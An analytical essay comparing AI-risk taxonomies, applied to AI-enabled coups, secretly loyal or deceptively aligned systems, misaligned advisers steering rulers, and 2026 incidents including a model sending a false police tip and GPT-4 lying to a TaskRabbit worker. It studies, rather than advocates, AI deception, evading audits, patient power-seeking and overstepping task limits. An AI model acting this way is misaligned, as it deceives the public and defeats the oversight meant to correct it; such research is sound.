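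The outcome of a takeover can be very different from its cause. In one scenario, a person releases a powerful AI system that seeks power on its own and then hands that power back to him. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) lists this as a possible path to an AI-enabled coup but leaves it out of its analysis. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside would probably count the system as a rogue AI for most of the scenario. Sorted by who ends up with power, the scenario is a human takeover.

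Sorting by who ends up with power doesn't require working out what anyone intended. But it is much harder to apply when a person holds an office and an AI system shapes their decisions in it.

### Three routes to an AI-enabled coup

Coup leaders have always needed soldiers to follow their orders and civil servants to keep the government running, and both can refuse. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI systems more capable than the best human experts could remove this check, even in an established democracy. They worry most about heads of state, military officials and the leaders of the projects that build the most advanced AI.

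The first route is *singular loyalty*, in which AI systems that openly obey one leader replace the people he used to depend on. In one of the report's examples, a military buys robots to replace soldiers during rising tension with a rival. The developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody decides which takes priority when they conflict, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order.

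A rough calculation suggests how many people AI could replace. Davidson and colleagues cite estimates that the largest AI company could have enough computing power by 2030 for about 10²³ operations per second, and that a human brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems were as efficient as the brain, the company could run at least one million copies of a human-level worker (10²³ ÷ 10¹⁷), which is more than the number of soldiers in most armies, and as many as ten billion (10²³ ÷ 10¹³).

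The second route is *secret loyalty*, in which an AI system appears to serve the public or its institution but covertly works for someone else. A chief executive could tell the AI systems that do his company's research to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation would do the same to the next, until an army was using weapons loyal to him. This goes further than a backdoor, which changes a model's behaviour only on a few rare inputs, because a secretly loyal system would look for ways to help its real master in any situation.

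In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to do this to a prominent system unnoticed, because it would take a lot of technical work. Researchers had trained models to hide their intentions, but the deception was basic and easy to discover. The danger grows once AI does most of the development work, because an executive would no longer need human engineers who might object or talk to a journalist.

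The third route is *exclusive access*, in which a few people have far better AI than everyone else for planning, persuasion, hacking and designing weapons. A company might have good safety reasons to keep these abilities from the public and most of its staff, but its chief executive could demand an exemption. Even a short lead might be enough, since Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, in the first four months after AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would bring as much AI progress as three years at recent rates.

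The report combines all three routes in a story set in 2030. The US government puts its AI development under one project, led by Nathan Reeves, who gradually replaces his researchers with AI systems that answer only to him. He starts to fear that the Pentagon will weaponise his work. His AI adviser suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him, and he agrees. Outside testers can't detect this loyalty. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, Reeves has combat robots surround the White House and declares himself head of state.

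The adviser comes up with the crucial idea in this story. It serves Reeves, but he has no good way to check that. If it had secretly made the systems loyal to itself, he would have seen the same proposal, the same clean test results and the same robots outside the White House. He would find out only when the systems refused one of his orders.

Davidson and colleagues don't read their story this way, but they do discuss the general possibility that someone might attempt a coup with AI systems without realizing that the systems are only pretending to be aligned. They think such a coup might well "temporarily succeed", until the systems seize power themselves. They explicitly place this mixed case in both groups in turn, first as a coup and later as an AI takeover. They also think people are less likely to use obviously misaligned systems for a coup, so a plotter whose systems are misaligned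 probably doesn't know it.

### Secret loyalty and misalignment

The two kinds of takeover can follow nearly the same steps. In both, developers build AI systems with superhuman abilities, and governments and armies come to rely on them. The systems then seize power, either for themselves in pursuit of their own aims (an AI takeover) or for a small group that controls them (a coup).

Davidson and colleagues see a close analogy between secret loyalty and deceptive alignment, in which a system hides its real aims. The difference is that someone installs a secret loyalty on purpose, while deceptive alignment emerges from training without anyone wanting it.

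This adds a possibility to the case of the steered ruler. The chief executive of the company that built the adviser could have made it secretly loyal to himself, and its goals might never have drifted. The ruler might see no difference, but this would be a human takeover because the executive would be steering him through the adviser.

An auditor who saw only the briefings might not be able to tell drift from secret loyalty. Davidson and colleagues recommend that auditors also examine a model's training data and training code. That could help because an executive who installs a loyalty may leave traces, such as training examples that reward the model for favouring him. Ordinary drift would leave only the ruler's ratings of the briefings.

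Someone who plans a coup also makes an AI takeover easier. He may have to train systems to conceal whom they serve and to pass every audit, and those systems may then be able to hide disloyalty from him. He may also rush systems into the army without proper tests, or carry out a plan from his AI adviser that he only half understands.

Many defences therefore work against both kinds of takeover. Audits can find hidden aims whoever put them there, and good security stops both employees and AI systems from tampering with the next model. A single national AI project is a possible exception. It might reduce the risk of misalignment by ending the race between companies, but it would leave very few people in charge of the most powerful AI. Davidson and colleagues advise against centralising development unless it is necessary to reduce other risks.

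### Which takeover would be worse

Whether a case counts as human or AI takeover matters more if one is worse than the other. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, from Forethought, which also published the coups report, argues that human takeover could be worse. Many people assume the opposite, since a human ruler would presumably want at least some people to live well. According to the paper, future AI systems can be expected to meet human moral standards better than a randomly chosen person would, partly because current models are already more patient, honest and selfless than people. It concedes that future training may focus more on economic output and make them less nice.

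The comparison with a random person may make human takeover look better than it would be, because someone who seizes a country probably has a worse character than average. But an AI system that seizes power would also be atypical, presumably because its training had gone wrong, so the behavior of today's chatbots is weak evidence of how it would act.

In a comment on an online summary of the coups report, one reader argued that the more usual view can lead to the uncomfortable conclusion that a human takeover is preferable to none. The reader assumed that an AI takeover would destroy all of the future's value and a human takeover only a tenth of it, and that a human takeover might prevent an AI takeover by ending much of the competition that makes one likely. If *p* is the chance of an AI takeover without a human one, the expected loss is *p* without a human takeover and 0.1 with one, so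 anyone who puts *p* above 10% should prefer the human takeover.

Another comment pointed out that this works only if a human takeover is as likely to replace a future in which AI takes over as one in which nobody does. Finnveden, who co-wrote the coups report, doesn't think the two are equally likely.

### What a handover would show

Finnveden's reason is that someone who stages a coup with AI has to trust the AI to seize power for them. Most people oppose the coup, so its leader can't easily use others to keep the AI under control. A misaligned AI would then have an excellent opportunity to keep the power for itself. If it hands the power to the leader instead, Finnveden takes this as a sign that alignment was going fairly well and that an AI takeover was unlikely anyway.

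In an invented example, AI systems are misaligned and would eventually take over in 30 of 100 possible futures. If coups succeeded equally often in all 100, the average successful coup would prevent a loss of 0.3 and cause a loss of 0.1. But if the misaligned systems in those 30 futures always keep power for themselves when a plotter uses them, human takeovers happen only in the other 70. There was no AI takeover to prevent in those futures, so each human takeover causes a loss of 0.1 without preventing any.

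Finnveden agrees with the first reader that an AI takeover would be much less likely after a successful coup, because the coup would end the race inside that country and the handover would be favorable evidence about alignment. Unlike that reader, he thinks that without the coup there would probably be no takeover of any kind.

Someone else in the discussion gave three reasons to doubt that the remaining risk would be much lower, one of which was that countries would still compete recklessly. Finnveden answered that AI must already be very capable before a coup like this is possible, so a country with a big lead could probably end the international race as well. He accepted that this doesn't work if the race is very close.

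The second objection was to using the handover as evidence. If people were useful to a misaligned AI system in taking over the United States, they might remain useful for some time. The system could leave the coup leader in place while it gathered more power, then remove him.

How much this weakens the evidence depends on how patient a misaligned system is likely to be. Suppose again that 30% of systems are misaligned, that an aligned system always hands power back, and that a misaligned one does so with probability *q*. After a handover, the chance that the system is misaligned is

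0.3*q* ÷ (0.3*q* + 0.7)

If misaligned systems never hand power back, then seeing a system do so lowers the chance that it is misaligned from 30% to zero. If they hand it back half the time, the chance falls to about 18%. If they do so nine times in ten, it is still about 28%, and the coup leader has learned almost nothing. A capable system with long-term aims would have good reason to hand power back and wait, so Finnveden's evidence is least useful for judging the systems that most worry people.

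The third objection was that a successful coup would be bad news. Almost nobody wants one, and some precautions against it, such as audits and better security, would also help prevent an AI takeover. A society that neglected these precautions probably neglected basic alignment work too. Finnveden's reply addresses only the other two objections. The third seems right, and it means that a coup followed by a handover is evidence in both directions.

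### A leader who only believes he is in charge

Finnveden largely conceded the second objection and said it raised a problem of definition. He asked whether a coup counts as a human takeover or an AI takeover if the AI systems are almost guaranteed to end up in power. In his example, the AI systems keep the human leader for now because he is convenient for international politics, and the leader believes he is in charge.

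His earlier argument holds only if the case counts as an AI takeover, because then an AI takeover would rarely follow a real human one. If the case counts as a human takeover, some human takeovers would be temporary, and an AI takeover would be quite likely to follow. He added that the label makes no practical difference, because it doesn't change how much human takeovers reduce the overall chance that AI systems end up in power.

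That is true of the overall chance, but the label still affects the figures people report. Two forecasters could expect the same futures and publish different figures for the risk of human takeover, because only one of them includes leaders like this. A government comparing the figures might think the forecasters disagreed about what is likely to happen.

Another online discussion, about what it means to solve the alignment problem, defines AI takeover as any scenario in which AI systems end up with most of the power or resources. A scenario can meet this definition even if people keep a little power and live quite well. The definition excludes systems that descend directly from human minds, such as a simulation of someone's brain.

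This definition doesn't require a coup or violence. It came in answer to a question about a society that gives AI systems legal rights, after which they lawfully acquire most of the wealth and political power. That would still be an AI takeover, but a *bad* one only if the systems seriously violate norms of cooperation, for example through violence or lawbreaking, or if the future turns out to have very little value.

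The definition classifies Finnveden's leader differently at different times. Suppose that a year after the coup, foreign governments will negotiate only with a human, and human crews still run the ports and power stations because they consider him the legitimate ruler. He could seriously damage the AI systems if he turned against them. Twenty years later, machines run the ports and power stations, and foreign governments are used to dealing directly with the AI systems, so the systems could remove him quickly and lose nothing.

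| What "power" means | Who has it after one year | Who has it after twenty years |
|---|---|---|
| Holding the highest office | The leader | The leader |
| Winning an open dispute today | The leader, or nobody clearly | The AI systems |
| Being almost sure to prevail eventually | The AI systems | The AI systems |

The second meaning is probably closest to what people ordinarily mean by having most of the power. By that meaning, the case is not an AI takeover after one year, but it is after twenty. The leader hasn't noticed any change, and he may not have lost power on any particular day.

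The words "end up" in the definition suggest that only the final outcome counts, which would make the story an AI takeover from the start. But nobody could apply the definition that way in the first year without knowing the future, and the label would be most useful then, because the leader could still do something about the AI systems. A forecast would be clearer if it gave a date and defined power at that date.

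### The easiest route to control

The leader in this dispute came to power through a coup, but an AI system could also gain power through someone who already holds office. Stories about AI takeover often feature secret drone armies or engineered viruses, and one argument is that they leave out how much power a few people, such as the US president and China's top leader, already have. A misaligned system that could persuade or manipulate one of them would gain influence over a whole security apparatus without building weapons of its own.

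Building a new centre of power takes a long time, and people notice it happening. Officials already coordinate around a head of government, and they tend to follow orders of doubtful legality in an emergency. Conquerors have relied on existing authority in this way. After 1945, the American occupation governed Japan through the emperor and the existing bureaucracy, whereas dismantling the Iraqi state in 2003 led to chaos.

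A seizure of power from the top also needs less active support than people imagine. Most officials only have to decide that not resisting is safer, and each step can be ambiguous enough to make that seem sensible. Courts and elections take months or years, and by then the result may be irreversible. If an AI system were steering a president, he might look much like any president who gathers power in a crisis, so the people around him would see little to object to.

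One objection to the argument is that stable democracies rarely have coups. Its defenders answer that modern seizures of power are often partly legal and even popular, as when Hitler used laws and emergency decrees to dismantle the Weimar Republic. They add that the historical record contains few independent cases, and that nobody has governed through a period of very rapid AI progress. These are good reasons not to feel safe, but they don't show that such a seizure is likely.

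Controlling one government would also not mean controlling the world if rival powers had similar AI. Courts, legislatures and opposition parties could use AI to watch the executive. The Japanese example is imperfect too, because the emperor knew who had won the war. He was more like the figurehead who chairs the electricity board than the steered ruler.

Still, the two kinds of takeover are hard to tell apart from outside, because the position that gives an ambitious person the best chance of seizing power also gives a misaligned AI system its best chance.

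### Aligned with whom

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that highly capable AI agents could cause a catastrophe if they are misaligned, and that people could use them to cause one if they are aligned. A system that reliably does what its user wants is less likely to take over on its own behalf, but it is also a better tool for a user who wants to take over.

They think many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, although in principle alignment doesn't have to. The effect depends partly on whether a system serves whoever gives it instructions or has a wider standard it won't violate. They recommend reducing the risk from aligned systems through more robust models, methods that keep AI under control even if it is uncooperative, and, above all, good governance.

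Davidson and colleagues likewise think that successful alignment wouldn't rule out a coup, because a few people could align AI with themselves.

The pairing describes a real trade-off for a developer choosing how to train a model. It fits the darker version of the steered ruler less well, because he wants to misuse the adviser and the adviser is also misaligned. Realigning the adviser with him wouldn't help his opponents. To help them, an engineer would have to align it with something else, such as the constitution, and the ruler would have to allow it.

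### The steered ruler by result

Davidson and colleagues don't discuss the steered ruler, so these placements are inferences. The first two years of the darker version resemble their first route, because the adviser is loyal to the ruler alone and helps him put his opponents in prison. Davidson and colleagues warn that loyal AI in government could help a leader target political opponents and eventually carry out an executive coup, meaning one from inside the government. These years fit here no matter who built the adviser. If the ruler's own ministry did, DeepMind's four areas wouldn't cover them, because those areas leave out harm that the developer wants.

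Whether he has carried out a coup depends on his country's laws. If he postponed the election without legal authority, he probably has. If an emergency law allowed it, the case is closer to what political scientists call backsliding, in which an elected leader gradually weakens the limits on his power. Davidson and colleagues cover both, and note that a plausible plotter would at first want much less power than he eventually takes.

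By the sixth year, the adviser has goals of its own. The closest match is the coup that temporarily succeeds before misaligned systems seize power. But that description implies that the systems turn on the plotter at some point, and the adviser never has to. It gains nothing by removing the ruler as long as he signs what it needs, so the human takeover may become an AI takeover without any single event that marks the change.

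The busy ruler never tried to seize anything, so his case isn't a human takeover. It could be an AI takeover, but only on a national scale, because the definition above concerns most power or resources overall, and one government has far less. Whether it counts as one within his country depends on who would win an open dispute. If he learned the truth and ordered his staff to switch the adviser off, they would probably do it, unless the officials it had picked stopped them. He has lost control of what his government does but could still regain it, much like Finnveden's leader after one year.

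If the slant in the briefings is only a habit, it is doubtful that anyone has taken over, even though the journalists are in prison. The case therefore has no obvious place in a division between human and AI takeover.

Some of the remedies in the coups report would help in every version. For example, Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. If the ruler's office had a second AI adviser from another company and gave both advisers the same ministry reports, any large difference between their briefings would be a warning. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many such safeguards, but they expect this to be harder if the safeguards are already in place and well argued for, or if the leader can't remove them alone, as with terms of service that a company enforces technically.

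### The human proxies by result

The case of the human proxies is simpler, because the AI system ends up with all the power gained. It has copies that its developer can't reach and the ability to black out a city. That is far less than most of the world's power, so this isn't yet an AI takeover, but it would be an early step towards one. What the helpers know doesn't change the classification. The workers are paid and the engineer gets the blackout he wanted, but none of them can tell the system what to do next.

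The answer could change if the system gave its helpers real power. A misaligned system might offer ambitious people help with their careers and gain influence through each of them. Suppose it made its figurehead the mayor of the city and let him run the schools and the police as he liked, while it kept control of the electricity grid. Both would have gained power, and the mayor would have done so with an AI system's help, as a coup leader does. Sorting the case would then require judging which of them had more power, and that could depend on whether the mayor could still run the city if the system cut off the electricity.

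## Three real incidents in which people and AI systems shared control

The steered ruler and the human proxies are invented cases, so we can add any detail a taxonomy needs. For real incidents, we have to rely on officials, companies and reporters, who often disagree and may not have published the fact that would decide a classification.

Three incidents from 2026 illustrate the problem: a missile strike on a school, a false tip to the police, and an AI agent that hired shop staff. All three happened after the four schemes used here were published, so each classification is an inference.

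### The strike on a school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war against Iran, two Tomahawk missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school and its grounds in the southern town of Minab. Most of the dead were children. A UN mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) gives at least 175, and Iranian state media reported 182.

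The school shares a block with buildings that the navy of Iran's Revolutionary Guard uses, and Just Security describes those buildings as a lawful military target. Satellite images showed that the school had its own entrance and new walls, and public information also showed that a school was there.

The Pentagon's main targeting software is the Maven Smart System, made by Palantir. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* explains that Maven lets military staff plan a strike in one program and cuts hours or days of work to minutes. Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school site as a target. David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believes a human made the final decision.

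People had several chances to catch the error. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* recounts that, according to three sources who spoke to CNN, staff ignored repeated warnings to recheck old intelligence for the sake of "expediency". The warnings appeared inside the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. The Decoder, drawing on the Los Angeles Times, reports that the military missed a note identifying the site as a school. Congress had created a Pentagon office to prevent accidental strikes on civilians, but The Public's Radio reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut it back dramatically soon after taking office in 2025.

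The Pentagon had investigated the strike but not published its findings by late October. Its preliminary conclusion, reported in March, was that the United States carried out the strike. A Washington Post story in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the strike to a probable intelligence error on the target list. Investigators sent their findings to US Central Command in April. An official told CNN that the delay since then was for further investigation, because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps. On 13 July, members of Congress called for the findings to be published (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*).

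### Who or what was at fault in Minab

The headlines contradict each other. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation based on accounts from officials involved in the unpublished review. Those officials listed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and over-reliance on AI as causes, but the headline mentions only AI. Semafor's sources blame people and say that AI was not the problem. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India.

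These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because over-reliance is a fault in how people use a system and can occur even when the software works exactly as its maker promised. Palantir and the officials would disagree only if Maven itself did something wrong, for example by recommending the site despite having information that children were there.

The most important missing fact is therefore what information Maven had about the site. If it used a database that still listed the building as part of a naval base, the strike was a mistake in Shah and colleagues' sense, since the harm depended on something the system could not have known. If the warnings were in Maven's input and it recommended the site anyway, the case is closer to misalignment, but an investigator would still have to find out why it did so. It may have lacked the skill to interpret the warnings, or it may have learned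 to ignore them because staff approve targets faster without them, which would mean it had acquired an aim that its designers would presumably reject.

Petraeus's point about the final decision doesn't settle this, because the steered ruler also makes the final decision. Semafor notes that reviewers who had only the old information would have had little reason to doubt that the area was military. A human could therefore have approved the target in good faith without adding any real check. This case differs from the steered ruler's in that nothing suggests Maven had aims of its own.

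The strike on the school could be both a mistake in DeepMind's scheme and a crime in law. Shah and colleagues use "mistake" for what a system did not foresee, and the word doesn't excuse the people involved. Human Rights Watch (2026) argued that the military's findings "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake", because the military must take all feasible precautions even when it doesn't mean to hit a school. The UN mission found grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime.

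The strike could also be a structural risk under the later of Shah and colleagues' two definitions, since the failures went back years and apparently nobody intended to hit a school. The definition in their summary excludes it, because a single officer could have prevented the strike by heeding the warnings.

Critch and Russell's tree classifies the strike differently, probably as Type 6, state weaponization, because the makers of targeting software intend it to help harm someone and are working for a state. The classification would be the same if Maven had recommended only real naval bases, since it depends on whether the creators meant to harm anyone, and the tree doesn't distinguish between a sailor and a schoolchild.

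In Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's scheme, the ignored warnings and the shrunken office suggest organizational risk. The AI race may be a second source of risk if the military used Maven to move faster than its opponent, but "expediency" could equally mean that staff were short of time.

The MIT scheme is the most sensitive to how people describe the incident. Its coders classify each description as written, so a coder who had only Erfan's headline would enter "AI" as the entity, and one who had only Semafor's would enter "human". A coder who read the full accounts could choose "human" as the main cause, or "other" because both contributed. Intent is also hard to code, because the planners expected to kill people at that address but didn't expect them to be children. The harm is unintentional only if the coder defines it as the deaths of civilians.

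### The false tip in Philadelphia

At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. Its developer, Anthropic, had asked it to invent example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then perform them. One page was from the police department's site on unsolved murders.

ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the form. The model falsely claimed that it might have information about the case and that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description around that time, on the street named on the page. It asked the police to get in touch if this was relevant.

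The tip did little damage. The police found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it never reached homicide investigators. They didn't explain why it had gone to spam. Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September but didn't tell them until 7 October, a delay the police called unacceptable.

People had a smaller part in this incident than in Minab. Staff at Anthropic set the task, ran it on live websites and wrote the rules, but nobody approved the tip before the model sent it. The rules barred Claude from buying anything, opening or signing in to accounts, giving out personal details and submitting "anything destructive", but they didn't forbid it to send forms. The model broke a rule if a false murder tip counts as destructive, as most detectives would probably say it does. Otherwise, it found a gap in the rules.

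Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts such behaviour into four groups, one of which covers cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. It judges that the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping when it can't complete a task. Persistence doesn't explain the tip well, because no restriction was blocking the model. It better explains another case in the same report, in which a model submitted forms on a government website instead of stopping just before that step.

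### Whether the model knew

Shah and colleagues distinguish a mistake from misalignment by whether the system knowingly caused harm. For the Philadelphia tip, "knowingly" could mean at least two things.

The model might have known that the tip was false, since it had just opened a random page and couldn't have seen anyone on a street. It is much less clear whether it knew that the form was live and that a detective could read the answer. The task was to make up examples, and the model may have filled in the form the way a programmer types "John Smith" into a test page.

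In ordinary speech, a model that took the form for an exercise did not knowingly mislead the police. But Shah and colleagues use "knowingly" more broadly, to cover any case where the system could in principle have predicted the reason for the harm. The page was plainly about a real murder, and a model trained on a large share of the internet could predict what a false tip does to an investigation. The tip is therefore probably misalignment, even if the model never considered the police. It would instead count as a mistake if something outside the model had misled it, for instance if the surrounding software had described the pages as copies.

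We still need to know how the model represented the form before it pressed the button. A record of its reasoning would help, though such records don't always show what drives a model's actions. Researchers could also rerun the episode with clearer information. Anthropic did this after separate incidents in which its models took offensive actions during cybersecurity exercises. When its researchers edited a transcript to make it clearer that the situation was not a simulation, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions, while acknowledging a greater possibility of real harm.

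If Haiku still sent the tip after being told that detectives read every submission, it would be hard to call the original tip a mistake. If it stopped, that would suggest it hadn't taken the form seriously the first time, but this evidence would be weaker, because a warning can change what a model does without showing what it assumed without one.

Applying the other schemes requires less information about the model's inner workings. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's organizational risks category covers the conduct of a company that runs a model on live websites with incomplete rules and doesn't notice the result for ten weeks. Their rogue AI category could apply too, because it includes proxy gaming, and completing a form is a poor proxy for doing something useful. In the MIT scheme, the entity is AI, and the harm is unintentional unless the model expected it.

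Critch and Russell's tree produces an odd result. One company built the model and surely expects its technology to have a major impact, so the next question is whether it expects a substantial risk to society. AI companies' leaders, including Anthropic's, have warned publicly about the dangers of AI. If such warnings count as a yes, the tip is Type 4, willful indifference. The same tip would be Type 3, "worse than expected", if the company had never considered the dangers. The result is fairer if the question is only about this use of this model, which Anthropic probably thought was harmless.

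### AI agents that hire or direct people

The best-known early case of an AI system using a person comes from a 2023 test. Before OpenAI released GPT-4, a nonprofit called the Alignment Research Center tested whether the model could gain resources for itself. According to OpenAI's report on GPT-4, the model messaged a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out bots. The worker asked whether he was dealing with a robot. The model, which the testers had told to reason out loud, wrote in its reasoning that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker, falsely, that it had a vision impairment, and he solved the puzzle.

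This is much stronger evidence of knowing than anything in the Philadelphia case, because the model wrote down its reason for lying before it lied. But the testers had set the goal and helped along the way, so the episode is better evidence of what GPT-4 could do than of what it would have done unprompted. The lie also probably did not go against the developer's intent, since OpenAI had arranged for the testers to look for this kind of behaviour.

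In 2026, an AI agent called Luna hired two people for a real shop in San Francisco. Luna chose them while the founders of Andon Labs watched, but the company became their legal employer, so people remained responsible for the staff.

Nobody has reported that Luna's hiring harmed anyone, so strictly speaking a risk taxonomy has nothing to classify. Any harm would most likely have been to applicants who never got an interview. If Luna had screened out applicants from a minority group, that would be misalignment, as with Shah and colleagues' biased lending system, whether or not the agent could explain its choices. We don't know how Luna decided whom to invite. An auditor could look for a pattern by comparing the 20 people it invited with the other applicants, or by sending it pairs of applications that differ only in the name.

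The classification would also depend on whether the founders would have overruled a bad offer. If they had reviewed Luna's choices and let a biased one stand, they would share the blame, and the entity category in MIT's taxonomy could change from "AI" to "other".

None of these incidents closely resembles the human proxies scenario, in which the employer has a harmful plan. The nearest recent evidence comes from simulations. In case studies on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, some agents pursue their own motives against a user's instructions, for example by steering a human coworker or "coaching a human proxy". The blog presents the case studies as fixed points that let developers measure similar failures and build safeguards. The simulations show that a model can behave this way in a made-up office, and the Luna case shows that real people will take a job from an AI agent, but no incident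 described here combines the two.

### The placements side by side

Critch and Russell's taxonomy covers harm to whole societies, and Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's covers catastrophes. The tip and the hiring are far too small for either scheme, so the table ignores scale and shows only which group each incident resembles. All the entries are inferred. The last row assumes that Luna's hiring was biased, which nobody has reported.

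| Incident | Critch and Russell | Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside | DeepMind (Shah and colleagues) | MIT (Slattery and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minab strike, February 2026 | Type 6, state weaponization | Organizational risk, perhaps also AI race | Mistake if Maven lacked the information about the school, possibly misalignment if it had it; structural by one definition | Human or other; unintentional; after deployment |
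| Philadelphia tip, July 2026 | Type 3 or Type 4 | Organizational risk, perhaps also rogue AI | Probably misalignment; mistake if something outside the model misled it | AI; probably unintentional; after deployment |
| Luna's hiring, 2026, if biased | Type 3, "worse than expected" | Rogue AI, as a case of proxy gaming | Misalignment | AI, or other if the founders let it stand; unintentional; after deployment |

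Most of the uncertainty in the DeepMind column comes from missing facts. The Pentagon could reduce it by publishing what Maven had on file about the school, and Anthropic could reduce it by testing how Haiku treats a form it has been told is real. These facts would also help with some of the MIT codes. If Maven never recommended the site, as some of Semafor's sources might expect, the entity would be coded as "human" and there would be little reason to choose "other".

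More facts wouldn't make the taxonomies agree. Minab is Type 6 under Critch and Russell's taxonomy because of what the software is for, and an organizational risk under Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside's because of how people ran the operation. Both descriptions can be true at once. If Maven did recommend the site and an officer approved it, "human" and "other" could also both be accurate. Even with a complete record of that morning, a coder would still have to decide whether to name the main cause or record that there were two.

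Whether the Philadelphia tip belongs under Type 3 or Type 4 depends partly on what Anthropic expected, which its internal documents might show. It also depends on whether "expect" refers to one model on one task or to AI in general, a question of definition that the documents can't resolve. Investigators who want to know what to fix can leave the classification open, because the gap in Haiku's instructions and the ten-week delay before anyone noticed the tip need fixing under either type.
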